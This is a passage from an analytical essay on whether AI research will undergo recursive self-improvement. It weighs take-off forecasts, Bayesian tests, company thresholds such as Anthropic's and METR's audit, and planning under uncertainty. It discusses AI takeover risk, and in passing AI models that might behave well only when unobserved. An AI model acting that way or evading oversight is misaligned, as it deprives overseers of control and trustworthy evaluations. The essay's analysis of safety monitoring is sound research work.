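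This reply also depends on a take-off story, one in which the middle period is long as well as continuous. If finding and fixing a serious fault takes three months, a two-year period allows eight attempts, while a six-week period is too short for even one. A review in Lawfare lists three open questions on which the book's thesis depends, including what happens before the first superhuman AI. The optimism of Barnett and colleagues depends on the same question.

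Yudkowsky and Soares use an analogy about enslaved dragons to argue that take-off speed is irrelevant: the dragons will roast their owners once they mature, however slowly they grow up. Barnett and colleagues reasonably object that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether a slow upbringing would help. Their argument also means that, by the book's own reasoning, evidence about take-off speed can neither confirm nor refute the prediction of catastrophe.

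### Replies to the essay

In an Effective Altruism Forum debate over a copy of the essay by Barnett and colleagues, one commenter argued that many AI risks would appear only in very capable systems, so the case for them has to be logical, and pointing to a lack of empirical evidence doesn't answer it. This is partly right. No experiment could overturn the algebra behind the threshold for r, for example, but a forecast also needs the actual value of r.

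Another commenter objected that the essay criticizes the book's version of the argument instead of the best one. Bostrom and others have argued that any powerful AI whose goals fail to capture human preferences would be dangerous, even if those goals aren't alien. Someone replied that fixing an argument can turn it into a different one, which Yudkowsky and Soares might reject. Similarly, refuting Yudkowsky's sudden leap by a single system does not refute Davidson's gradual software explosion, but people who switch from the first to the second have changed their prediction and should say so.

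S.K. defends the book against the observation that today's AI doesn't plot to kill everyone. S.K. argues that no existing model could take over or survive without people, so plotting would gain it nothing. This is the threshold defence again. It is plausible, but it means that good behaviour by present models can't count against the theory, which was much of the essay's complaint. S.K. also cites the AI 2027 scenario, in which a company improves its models step by step but misses dangerous goals in one of them until that model's successor turns hostile. A scenario can show that such a failure is conceivable, but not that it is likely.

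Some readers distrusted the essay because of who wrote it. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu founded Mechanize, whose stated long-term goal is to enable "the automation of all valuable work in the economy", and they would lose a great deal if governments acted on the book. Barnett answered that he had published hundreds of sceptical comments and posts since 2023, before he had any plan to start such a company, though he accepted that he stands to profit from his views far more than Yudkowsky does from his. Another reader pointed out that motivated reasoning works by self-deception, so a sincere record doesn't settle the matter. Yudkowsky's institute also relies on donors who fear AI. These interests are a reason to check both sides' factual claims closely, but they don't affect whether a theory makes predictions.

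### Whether falsifiability is symmetric

Some defenders of the case for AI risk argue that a theory is falsifiable only in comparison with another theory. If two people expect the same observations for five years and disagree only about the sixth, nothing in the first five can favour one over the other, so the sceptic's theory is as unfalsifiable as the believer's. People who warned about AI did make predictions that could be tested against the views of those who thought human-level AI was impossible or centuries away. On this view, sceptics who have since accepted that powerful AI is coming, and who dispute only its effects, can't fairly complain that both sides now expect the same things.

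Barnett and colleagues use the stricter and more common meaning, which requires a theory to rule something out, whatever its rivals predict. The sceptic's claim that there will never be a take-off meets this requirement, because a single take-off would disprove it. The claim that there will be a take-off some day does not, because it is compatible with any number of years without one.

In 1934 the philosopher Karl Popper proposed the stricter standard, that a theory is scientific only if its predictions are specific enough for some possible observation to prove it wrong. Jang's *Underdetermination at the frontier* complicates this with the Duhem–Quine thesis, named after the physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. Nobody can test a hypothesis alone, because every prediction also relies on assumptions about instruments, conditions and other theories. When a prediction fails,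 we can't tell by logic alone whether the hypothesis or one of the assumptions is wrong.

The hypothesis that r is above 1 rules out slow progress in 2029 only if AI has taken over all the research by then, the company hasn't lost computing power, extra copies of an AI help as much as extra people, and the index of progress measures something real. If progress turns out to be slow, a supporter can give up any one of these four assumptions and keep the hypothesis.

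Jang illustrates the problem with two cases from astronomy. In 1846, Uranus wasn't following the orbit that Newton's laws predicted. The astronomer Urbain Le Verrier kept the laws and proposed that an unseen planet was pulling Uranus off course. That planet turned out to be Neptune. He later explained an anomaly in Mercury's orbit the same way, with a planet he called Vulcan, but Vulcan didn't exist. Newton's laws were at fault, and the anomaly went unexplained until Einstein formulated general relativity in 1915.

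Jang goes too far in concluding that no evidence can decide in advance between a self-improving loop and a plateau. Le Verrier had no way of knowing which assumption to revise, but both times he defended Newton's theory, he predicted a planet that astronomers could look for. Requiring a new, testable prediction would work for AI too. "The agents are one generation short" is an acceptable defence if the person making it says which generation will be enough and accepts the result.

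The defenders of symmetry are right that an observation favours one theory over another only if the two theories gave it different probabilities. But Barnett and colleagues are also right that to earn support, a theory has to make predictions that could fail, since a theory that fits every outcome can gain only when a rival's more specific prediction fails.

### Bottlenecks and gradual progress under the same test

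Toner and colleagues found that people who expected rapid progress to superintelligence and people who expected a plateau both relied on assumptions that let them explain away contrary evidence. One of their examples is that AI models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. People who expect slow progress see this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while people who expect fast progress blame the software around the model and think performance will catch up once the tools improve.

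Sceptics can reinterpret evidence of rapid automation in the same way. If AI takes over more research tasks every month, they can say that these tasks are unusually easy to describe and check, so the trend only brings research closer to the next bottleneck. If nobody has observed that bottleneck, it may not exist, or it may not have started to slow research yet.

Toner and colleagues describe four ways in which automation could proceed:

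- **Explosion:** automation raises research productivity tenfold, then a hundredfold and more, and quickly overcomes any bottlenecks.
- **Fizzle:** automation keeps spreading, but the resulting discoveries are too small to drive further improvement.
- **Amdahl's law:** some tasks resist automation and limit the speed of the whole process.
- **Expanding pie:** researchers keep finding new kinds of contribution that AI can't yet make.

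All four stories predict more automation in the early stages, so Anthropic's report that Claude leads a growing share of its research does little to show which is right. The expanding pie is especially hard to refute because its supporters can point to a new task people have taken up whenever AI takes over an old one. But rapid progress after people have stopped contributing would contradict it, and Toner and colleagues suggest watching whether researchers keep moving to new tasks that are hard to automate.

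A bottleneck story becomes testable when its author names the limiting input and the ceiling it imposes. With equal weights and σ at 0.5, for instance, research effort on the same chips can at most double. If effort triples, the story has failed, even if someone then correctly predicts that data will be the next limit, because that is a new story.

Someone who claims that a bottleneck would stop AI research might also fall back on saying that the bottleneck lies outside the AI company. Some workshop participants thought that AI might completely automate AI research and still need costly data or slow trial and error to be useful elsewhere. That is a serious possibility, but it does not support the original claim about AI research itself.

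The word "gradual" also needs care, because almost any change is gradual if the intervals are short enough. Christiano's test avoids this problem by fixing a measure and an interval: world output must double over four years before it doubles in any one year. If output grew by 3%, 5%, 8% and 12% in successive years, it would be only 31% higher at the end. A doubling in the fifth year would then prove him wrong, even if it resulted from many small innovations.

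### How much one observation should count

Few observations will refute any of these stories outright, but many can shift the odds between them. The rule is

new odds = old odds × (probability of the observation on one story / its probability on the other)

Suppose a loop story gave an 80% chance to a measurable acceleration of AI research by the end of 2026, and a bottleneck story gave it 30%. Observing the acceleration multiplies the odds in favour of the loop by 80/30, or about 2.7. Observing none multiplies them by 20/70, or about 0.29. If these are the only two stories under consideration, the results are as follows:

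| Probability of the loop story beforehand | If research accelerates | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 7% |
| 50% | 73% | 22% |
| 80% | 91% | 53% |

Someone who began fairly sceptical should become much less sceptical but remain doubtful. An event that is equally likely under both stories doesn't change their relative odds. If AI writing more of its developers' code was 95% likely under both, seeing it happen multiplies the odds by 1, however much code it writes. The acceleration that came with reasoning models in 2024 is similarly uninformative, since it didn't depend on AI doing the research.

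The 80% and 30% are only illustrative, and they apply to an actual acceleration, whereas METR's finding of a roughly twofold acceleration at Anthropic is a report of one and could be wrong. If evaluators report an acceleration 90% of the time when it is real and 30% of the time when it isn't, the chance of such a report is 78% under the loop story and 48% under the bottleneck story. The factor then falls from 2.7 to 1.6. Outsiders should therefore update less on a measurement they can't check.

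Multiplying the factors for several reports works only if the reports are independent. Three independent observations with a factor of 2.7 each would raise the odds about nineteen-fold, but the published figures on Anthropic aren't independent.

The same arithmetic applies if supporters of the bottleneck story respond to an acceleration by saying that the shortage will come later. Suppose they were evenly split beforehand between two versions of the story. In one, the shortage already limits research, and acceleration has a 10% chance. In the other, the shortage will limit research only later, and the chance is 50%. The average is the 30% used above. After an acceleration, they should put five-sixths of their confidence in the later version. Moving to it is therefore justified, but the acceleration still makes the bottleneck story as a whole less likely relative to the loop story.

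A speed-up can also favor one loop story over another, even though people expect loop stories to predict acceleration. The AI Futures Project's August model gave less than a 4% chance to the speed-up that its forecasters inferred in November. If a rival model had given it a 10% chance, the observation would favor the rival by a factor of more than 2.5.

### Observations that would count against each story

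Toner and colleagues arrange the tasks of AI research on a ladder, from engineering, through running experiments and generating ideas, to strategy and leadership. As of January 2026, they knew of no benchmarks for the top two rungs. They warn that data on those rungs may appear only shortly before full automation, and suggest measuring how long AI takes to climb the lower ones. Because the data may come so late, it is more important for forecasters to commit to their predictions early.

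Company targets are useful reference points, but they aren't forecasts. In October 2025, in a statement that Jang quotes, OpenAI's Sam Altman set a goal of "a true automated AI researcher" by March 2028 and said the company might totally fail. Missing that date therefore wouldn't refute any theory. OpenAI has since announced that it met Altman's other goal, an automated research intern by September 2026, but it used its own definition and measurements, so the announcement would be a weak test of anyone's forecast.

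If AI takes over all of OpenAI's research in March 2028, some loop and bottleneck stories give conflicting predictions for August 2029. Chan and colleagues' estimate of r implies that progress would be ten times as fast within about 17 months, while a compute bottleneck with a σ of 0.5 implies that it could never be more than twice as fast. Both predictions ignore growth in the stock of chips, so anyone comparing them with actual progress would have to subtract its effect. If full automation comes later, the test can fairly be delayed by the same number of months, because both predictions depended on full automation from the start.

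Yudkowsky's sudden leap is the hardest story to test in this way, because it comes with no date and little warning. The other stories do exclude some observations, or at least make them unlikely:

| Family | Version | Observation that would count against it | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback loop | Chan and colleagues, with r at about 1.4 and no shortage of compute | Progress is at most twice as fast 17 months after full automation | August 2029, if automation comes in March 2028 |
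| Scarce input | Compute bottleneck with equal weights and σ at 0.5 | Progress is well over twice as fast on the same chips | August 2029, on the same condition |
| Milestone | Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's early-2026 estimate of "maybe only 1-2 years" | AI still can't build its successor autonomously | Early 2028 |
| Milestone | Kokotajlo's August 2026 forecast, which gave this outcome a 10% chance | No automated coder, although nobody has slowed development | April 2030 |
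| Milestone | Vinge's 1993 forecast | No greater-than-human intelligence | End of 2030 |
| Many innovations | Erdil and Barnett's broad automation | AI replaces AI researchers before it takes over a large share of ordinary jobs | March 2028, if OpenAI meets its target |
| Many innovations | Jones and Tonetti's earlier calibration | AI-driven acceleration has raised output by far more than 4% | 2040 |
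| Many innovations | Christiano's slow take-off | World output doubles in one year without first doubling over four | The first year in which output doubles |

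## Strategies built on one variable

Governments and companies have to act before they know which of these stories is right, so some planners base their strategy on the value they expect one variable to take. But a forecast of fast take-off supports a particular strategy only with further assumptions about who will be ahead when it happens, what they could do with their lead, and whether the strategy would change the result. People who agree about the variable can recommend opposite strategies if they disagree about these assumptions.

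### Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other resources big enough for one project to achieve complete world domination. His variable is the length of the take-off, which he compares with the gap between the leading project and its nearest rival. In past races for strategic technologies, that gap was typically a few months to a few years. The Soviet Union, for example, tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States did. If take-off lasts days or weeks, the leader will probably finish before anyone else starts. If it lasts decades, several projects will go through it at the same time. Either outcome is possible if it lasts months or years.

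A lead of a given length gives a larger advantage when progress is faster. Suppose the leader is three months ahead. If capability doubles every eight months, the leader's AI is about 1.3 times as capable as its rival's. The factor is 8 if capability doubles every month and about 8,000 if it doubles every week.

The plan depends heavily on the leader keeping its three-month lead. A rival might steal the leader's methods, hire its staff or learn from its products. If that cuts the lead to one week, the leader's AI is only twice as capable as its rival's, even when capability doubles weekly. The leader also has to turn its advantage into power before anyone can respond, and being far ahead in software research doesn't immediately provide factories or an army.

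Bostrom concluded that researchers should solve the problem of controlling a superintelligent system before anyone builds one, and that projects should collaborate early so that none neglects safety in order to finish first. Solving the control problem in advance is most urgent if take-off is fast, because the first system may then face no serious opposition. If take-off is slow, or secrets leak quickly, one project's mistake is less likely to be final, and planners have to devote more of their effort to managing competition between many AI systems and their owners.

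### Aschenbrenner's case for a national project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied similar reasoning to states in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. His variable was effective compute, which he expected to grow roughly 100,000-fold between 2023 and the end of 2027, so he considered human-level AI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". He thought automated researchers could then compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less.

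He needed several more premises to turn this into a policy. One was that a lead of a year or more in superintelligence could give as decisive a military advantage as the American-led coalition had over Iraq in 1991. Another was that China would compete seriously and could steal what it needed, because AI companies guarded their secrets badly. He also thought no start-up could handle superintelligence. He concluded that the US government would have to take charge, and expected some form of national project by 2027 or 2028.

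In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China took up the idea and recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop human-level AI. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang objected in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that rivals would see such a project as a bid for domination and might sabotage it. Private companies have provided most of the money for AI development. According to ETV Bharat, the Trump administration was still encouraging those companies to police themselves on safety in November 2026. Aschenbrenner's date for a national project hasn't passed, but so far events have followed his technical forecast more closely than his political one.

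If the variable takes another value, much of the plan loses its justification. If take-off lasted decades, a one-year lead wouldn't be decisive, and a government would have little reason to take over an industry to secure that lead. Better protection against theft would still be worth having.

The forecast also doesn't settle whether to race. Lifland and colleagues, who wrote AI 2027, now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, which is close to Aschenbrenner's timing. Like him, they fear espionage, and they think China could probably steal the training recipe for such a system and maybe the model itself. But they want developers to stop, because they think companies aren't on track to align it, meaning to make it reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. Aschenbrenner considered alignment solvable and wanted a lead over China partly so that the United States could use some of that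 lead to work on safety. They therefore disagree mainly about alignment, which measuring take-off speed can't test.

### The calls to pause or pace development

In an essay published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", ETV Bharat reports. He attributed recent advances mainly to AI's growing ability to build its successors, and wanted to give safety measures time to catch up. He also proposed placing outside evaluators in the leading companies. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call for a slowdown, according to The Indian Express, while Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang and President Trump opposed it.

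According to DW11 (2026), in *DW11's Shortform*, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies have signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development. No chief executives had signed, though OpenAI's chief scientist had.

Lifland and colleagues go further and call for a pause or a substantial slowdown, ideally an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Christiano, who is best known for predicting a "slow" take-off and now sits on OpenAI's board, takes a similar position in a personal capacity. thezvi reports that Christiano wants a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state, and that he thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. Mother Jones quotes him as seeing a "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers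 of people or overthrows the government, but calls that timing an outlier.

All of these proposals depend on a comparison between two speeds. Suppose AI would reach some dangerous level in 24 months at its earlier pace, and developers need 18 months of safety work before then. The acceleration factor decides whether they have enough time:

| Pace of AI progress, compared with earlier | Dangerous level arrives after | Safety work finishes |
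|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 months | 6 months early |
| 1.3 | 18 months | Roughly on time |
| 2 | 12 months | 6 months late |
| 3 | 8 months | 10 months late |

METR's range for Anthropic, from 1.3 to 3, covers both a case where developers need no slowdown and one where they need a slowdown of most of a year. At a factor of 2, they would have to slow down by about a third.

The table also assumes that AI doesn't speed up safety work. If AI sped it up as much as everything else, then at a factor of 2 the safety work would take nine months and finish three months early. METR measured AI's acceleration on tasks that are easy to grade. Many safety questions are harder to grade, such as whether a model would behave well when it believes nobody is watching. It is therefore plausible that AI speeds up safety research less than other work, but this is still an assumption that the proposals depend on.

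People who expect slower progress can reject the urgency without disputing the reasoning. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues against the forecasts using little data from Anthropic, which has released less detail than OpenAI or Google, so his case doesn't answer METR's finding there. If he is right about the industry as a whole, an immediate pause would be premature, but the tools the employees request in their letter would still be useful whenever acceleration came. Support for a pause justified only by the date 2027 could also collapse in January 2028 if nothing had happened. thezvi argues more generally that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it assumes 2027 and has no fallback.

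The other premise is that competitors will slow down as well. Anthropic addressed this in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads it as saying that the company will accept embedded evaluators but won't slow down alone. On his reading, Anthropic's core business plan is to "close the loop" of recursive self-improvement, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. A company can hold that view and still sincerely want everyone to slow down, because in a race nobody gains by stopping first. But Amodei's call then commits Anthropic to very little unless its rivals agree.

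### Thresholds inside companies

A company safety threshold turns reasoning about a single variable into a rule. The company picks a variable and a critical value, and says beforehand what it will do when the variable reaches that value.

Anthropic's rule is part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary safety commitments, and concerns "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the July 2026 version. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in its assessment of Anthropic. By her account, Anthropic has reached the threshold when both of these conditions hold:

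1. It observes or expects overall capabilities to be improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research.
2. The acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating the research, rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

The word "expects" means that Anthropic can cross the line based on a forecast. The second condition doesn't require AI to account for a full doubling by itself, so METR's guess that AI causes about 80% of the increase wouldn't keep Anthropic below the line.

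80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that by the time Anthropic crosses the threshold, it plans to have security that should stop even the world's best-resourced hackers from stealing its AI, and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development. These measures are demanding, but they would allow development to continue.

Doubling overall progress takes a great deal of help from AI. Cotra treats capability as the product of training compute and better software. If each used to contribute half of the growth and compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve about three times as fast to double the total, because (1 + 3) / 2 = 2. Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally and σ is 1, tripling the pace of software progress takes about nine times the labour. Cotra puts the range at four to nine times,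 and thinks the present figure may be nearer ten because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. A threshold of 2 for overall progress could therefore be equivalent to a threshold of about 10 for staff productivity, and two companies whose thresholds sound similar may have set them at very different levels of AI help.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its counterpart to Anthropic's policy, has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model is High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. It is Critical if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that similar progress took in 2024 and keeps this up for several months. OpenAI said it would halt further development at the Critical level until it had specified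 adequate safeguards. Anthropic's threshold of a twofold acceleration is far above the High level and far below the Critical one. In February 2026, OpenAI judged that GPT-5.3-Codex was below High. Seven months later it announced an automated research intern that does well-defined tasks lasting a few days, which sounds close to the High definition.

Google has its own levels for automated and accelerated machine-learning research, and its model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists both as not reached, according to FutureSearch, a forecasting service. FutureSearch gives roughly a 30% chance of a reported crossing by late 2027. Such a report would rest on Google's own judgment, because the company that trains the model also decides whether it has crossed a level.

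### The August report and METR's review

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic placed itself below its threshold, writing in the public version that AI had sped up progress "by less than a factor of 2". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the 186-page document, notes that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with less confidence than before.

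In its November review of that part of the report, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed their early warning threshold. According to ETV Bharat, METR also said that the public document "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". A crossed threshold is compatible with low risk, because an early warning is only useful if it comes before the danger. Anthropic could therefore have announced a crossing in August without saying that its models were unsafe.

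Anthropic's S-1, which Cotra quoted in early November, said the company "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thought it already had. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic said in a filing soon afterward that it had crossed the threshold, judging by the current pace and what it expected from its next models. It said it was evaluating the implications but did not announce what it would do.

### How a single trigger fails

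The measurement may be too imprecise for the rule. If the uncertainty around METR's estimate of 1.9 is treated as a rough bell curve, there is about a 40% chance that the true figure is above 2, and a yes-or-no rule has no provision for a 40% chance. More careful work on the same data would not have helped much, because a change from 1.97 to 2.03 would reverse the answer without changing the danger.

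Different assumptions about the baseline can change the estimate much more than that. Ord points out that Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. 80,000 Hours reports that allowing for this jump reduces the acceleration to about 1.4. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that METR relied mainly on other evidence, which Anthropic redacted. Tadepalli expected to cast doubt on METR's result, but was convinced by it after checking public data to see whether Anthropic had merely been catching up with its rivals. However, METR compares the present with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas Anthropic's policy refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. If an earlier sustained rate was 20% above METR's baseline, the factor under the policy is only about 1.6.

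It also matters who does the measuring. Anthropic wrote the August report, holds the data and decided what METR could publish. Under the stricter terms for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), Anthropic could veto publication altogether. It didn't, and it made no redactions, but an evaluator that wants to be invited back has some reason to be tactful. Mother Jones contrasts the arrangement with the rigorous independence of bank examiners. Six METR staff are to have "employee-like" access, which would help, though Anthropic can withdraw it. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, backs the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company instead.

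Anthropic's interests could bias the estimate either way. Crossing the threshold brings expensive obligations and bad publicity, which gives the company a reason to estimate low. But a high estimate might please investors who have read that the business depends on closing the loop.

Timing is probably the hardest problem to fix. METR published its judgement on the July models 16 weeks after the date it concerned. At twice the old pace, Anthropic would have made more than seven months of ordinary progress in that time, and it had already finished training newer models. OpenAI's test for the Critical level builds in a longer delay. If "several months" means three, a company moving at five times its 2024 pace would make 15 months of progress at the 2024 rate before the test could confirm that pace.

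Safeguards also take time to build. Suppose the acceleration factor grows at a constant percentage rate from 1 to 2 over a year, and better security takes six months to install. To have that security in place when the factor reaches 2, the company has to start installing it at about 1.4. That level is hard to recognise, given that METR's alternative analyses of the same data ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. The safeguards also have to work once they are installed. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in the classifiers that guard against chemical and biological misuse.

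### Why keep a trigger

The main argument for a threshold is that a company sets it before it knows how burdensome the obligation will be. A company that decides what to do only after building a valuable model can always find reasons to treat that model as an exception. A company with a threshold on record at least has to explain why it is departing from it.

Outsiders can also check a number. If Anthropic had said only that its research was significantly faster, METR could hardly have disputed it. Because Anthropic claimed less than a factor of 2, METR could compare the claim with the company's private figures and report that one of them was 1.97. Because of the threshold, Anthropic later addressed the question in a document for investors, where false statements can have legal consequences. The analysis McCandlish promised is also supposed to cover where the company stands relative to its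 policy.

Audits can improve the reasoning as well as the number. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February 2026 edition, concluded that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low. By May, METR had updated its review to anticipate changes to the report, and it expected Anthropic to make similar changes to the public version. Mowshowitz had been sceptical of risk reports, but in *Anthropic Risk Report* he says he now thinks he was wrong, because Anthropic has used them to reveal alarming information that it didn't have to disclose.

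A company need not wait for proof that it has crossed the threshold. If there is a 40% chance that it has, precautions are worth taking when they cost less than 40% of the harm they would prevent. The company could promise to act unless an outside evaluator is confident that the factor is below 2. Under that rule, an estimate of 1.97 would have required action in August.

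## Planning without a single decisive variable

Some planners avoid basing their plans on one variable because they think none is decisive. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, expect AI's effects to depend on many slow processes, so knowing the exact value of r (the returns to research) would change little in their plans. Other planners accept that r, or the compute needed for experiments, may well be decisive, but they don't expect anyone to know its value in time. Both groups tend to recommend a mix of measures that covers several futures, but they disagree about measurement, because planners who think an unknown variable could be decisive have good reason to seek a better estimate of it.

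Noah Smith, an economist who writes the blog Noahpinion, sets the variable aside for another reason. He thinks that knowing it wouldn't help.

### Smith's case against the explosion debate

Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, starts from the claim that if an explosion is possible, it will happen. Halving the pace of progress would only delay it, for example from 2032 to 2037 or from 2028 to 2030. Only a complete halt would prevent it, and he agrees with Vinge that competition makes a halt impossible. He also doesn't expect the extra years to help safety research much, because once progress became explosive, human researchers would fall behind immediately and superintelligent AI would decide on its own alignment.

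He then argues that steady progress will transform the world anyway. He points out that nobody counts AI's leap in mathematics, which Patel also cites, as an intelligence explosion. He expects AI to be superhuman in most fields within a fairly small number of years at the present rate. He also doubts that smooth progress in AI would have smooth economic effects. He cites studies of electrification and computerised machinery to argue that a technology usually has little economic effect until adopting it makes economic sense, and then has a large effect in a short time.

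His claim about delay is strongest if AI becomes godlike almost as soon as it crosses a threshold, as in the explosion he describes. It is weaker if each cycle of the loop takes at least a few months, as Ord expects. In that case, governments could still restrict chips or training runs after the explosion had started, if they had the means.

Several people calling for a slowdown want it to acquire those means. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, stresses that people must use the extra time well. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, would slow down now until people have the security, governance and risk management to slow down later, when it matters more. The employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asks for tools that would give society "the option to buy time". These proposals are meant to increase people's ability to stop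 AI, which Smith treats as fixed.

If superintelligent AI will decide on its own alignment, it also matters a great deal what that AI is like when the intelligence explosion begins. Humans can influence this only through work done beforehand, so Smith's premise makes extra years before the explosion more valuable.

The extra years might still achieve little. Christiano puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can, and he thinks it remains exceptionally high even with realistic policy responses. If a two-year delay cut the risk from 50% to 40%, most of the danger would remain, but the reduction would be worth far more than the few extra years with loved ones that Smith has in mind.

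The claim that steady progress is transformative anyway has mixed support. A July post on the same blog, *What will more intelligence actually do for us?*, says that artificial superintelligence is "certainly here" but that the world "remains much the same", with no significant disruption to employment. Smith's account of adoption could explain the delay, since a technology can improve for years before it is worth using. But it also means that nobody can predict the date of the transformation from capability trends alone.

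Even if both paths lead to superhuman AI, they leave different amounts of time for correcting mistakes and can call for different policies. A government that expects steady progress might focus mostly on jobs and taxation, while one that expects explosive progress has to worry much sooner about losing control of the AI systems. Smith's argument is stronger if he means that much preparation is useful either way, and planners have several methods for identifying it.

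### Robust decision making

Analysts traditionally predict the future, as a best estimate or a set of probabilities, and then look for the best plan. In *Shaping the next one hundred years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) proposed methods for long-term policy that became known as robust decision making. These methods start from a plan and search for futures in which it fails.

The approach is for organisations that can't agree on a forecast. *Robust policy analysis for complex open systems* notes that many methods require a model, probabilities and a measure of value from the start, which makes them less useful when people have none of these. Popper, Lempert and Bankes (2005), in *Shaping the Future*, warn that under such uncertainty people often do nothing, or take steps that make the long-term outlook worse.

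An analyst needs candidate plans, a range for each uncertain factor, at least one model of how plans and factors produce results, and a standard for success. A computer then runs every plan through hundreds or thousands of combinations of those factors. The analyst looks for conditions the failures share, changes the plan to cope with them, and runs it again. The analyst ends up with a description of where each plan fails and what it would take to fix it. The people in charge still have to choose between the plans.

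As a small example for AI, suppose a government sends evaluators into AI companies every six months, and the plan fails if the capability they monitor more than doubles before their next report. Before any acceleration, capability doubles every eight months. The uncertain quantities are the factor by which progress accelerates and the time the evaluators take to write their report.

| Inspections | Time to report | Plan fails if progress is faster than |
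|---|---|---|
| Every 6 months | None | 1.33 times the old pace |
| Every 6 months | 2 months | The old pace |
| Every 3 months | None | 2.67 times the old pace |
| Every 3 months | 2 months | 1.6 times the old pace |

Officials who disagree about whether progress will speed up by a factor of 1.5 or 2.5 can still agree that inspecting every six months is inadequate. The table also shows that faster reporting matters a great deal, which officials might never have noticed if they had debated only take-off speed.

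RAND, the research organisation where robust decision making began, has applied the method to defence. In *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty*, Lempert, Warren and colleagues (2016) used it to choose what mix of munitions to buy, and found one strategy that did well over a wide range of plausible futures. In the AI literature, *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) cites work on robust decision making, including a study of British state support for nuclear programmes.

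Modelling is harder for AI than for missiles. Analysts have a fairly good idea of what a missile does, but economists don't agree on how labour and compute combine in AI research. An analyst can run several rival models, but this helps only if one of them is roughly right. The results also depend on the range of values tested. If the analyst above had considered only acceleration factors from 1 to 1.3, six-monthly inspections with instant reports would have passed every test.

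People can misread the output too. A plan that succeeds in 90% of the runs doesn't have a 90% chance of success, because the analyst chose which combinations to run and how many of each.

### Minimax regret

Planners can compare plans by hand when there are only a few plans and futures. A plan's regret in a given future is the difference between its score and the best score any available plan gets in that future. Under the minimax regret rule, planners pick the plan whose largest regret across those futures is smallest.

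Suppose a government has three plans. It can bet on a fast take-off, with emergency powers and heavy security at AI companies. It can bet on slow progress, with retraining and gradual regulation. Or it can take a staged approach that starts with measures useful in any future and expands some of them as evidence arrives. The scores below are illustrative, with higher numbers being better:

| Plan | Fast world | Compute-limited world | Slow world | Largest regret |
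|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on fast | 60 | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Bet on slow | 0 | 60 | 80 | 60 |
| Staged | 45 | 55 | 65 | 15 |

If take-off turns out to be slow, a government that bet on a fast one gets 20 points when it could have had 80. If take-off is fast, a government that bet on a slow one gets nothing when it could have had 60. The staged plan is never more than 15 points behind the best option, so the rule selects it.

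The rule can be applied without probabilities, but they are a useful check. If the compute-limited and slow worlds are equally likely, the staged plan also has the highest average score whenever the fast world's probability is between about 18% and 67%. People who put the probability of a fast take-off at 20% and at 60% can therefore support the same plan. Outside that range, another plan has a higher average score, though not by much. At 10%, for example, the staged plan averages 58.5 points and the bet on slow averages 63.

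The rule's choice can change when somebody proposes another plan, even a bad one. Suppose an adviser suggests an extreme emergency programme that scores 110 in the fast world and zero in the other two. Its largest regret is 80, so the rule rejects it. But it raises the best score in the fast world to 110, which raises the staged plan's largest regret to 65. The bet on fast still has a largest regret of 60, so the rule now picks the bet, even though nothing about the staged plan or the world has changed. An official could therefore get the answer they wanted by adding the right decoy.

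The scores are also hard to defend because they put lives, jobs, freedom and national security on one scale, and a 15-point gap means little unless the people affected accept that scale.

### Scenario sets with several axes

Governments have mostly used a less mathematical method to plan for AI. They describe a few contrasting futures and ask how well each policy would work in them.

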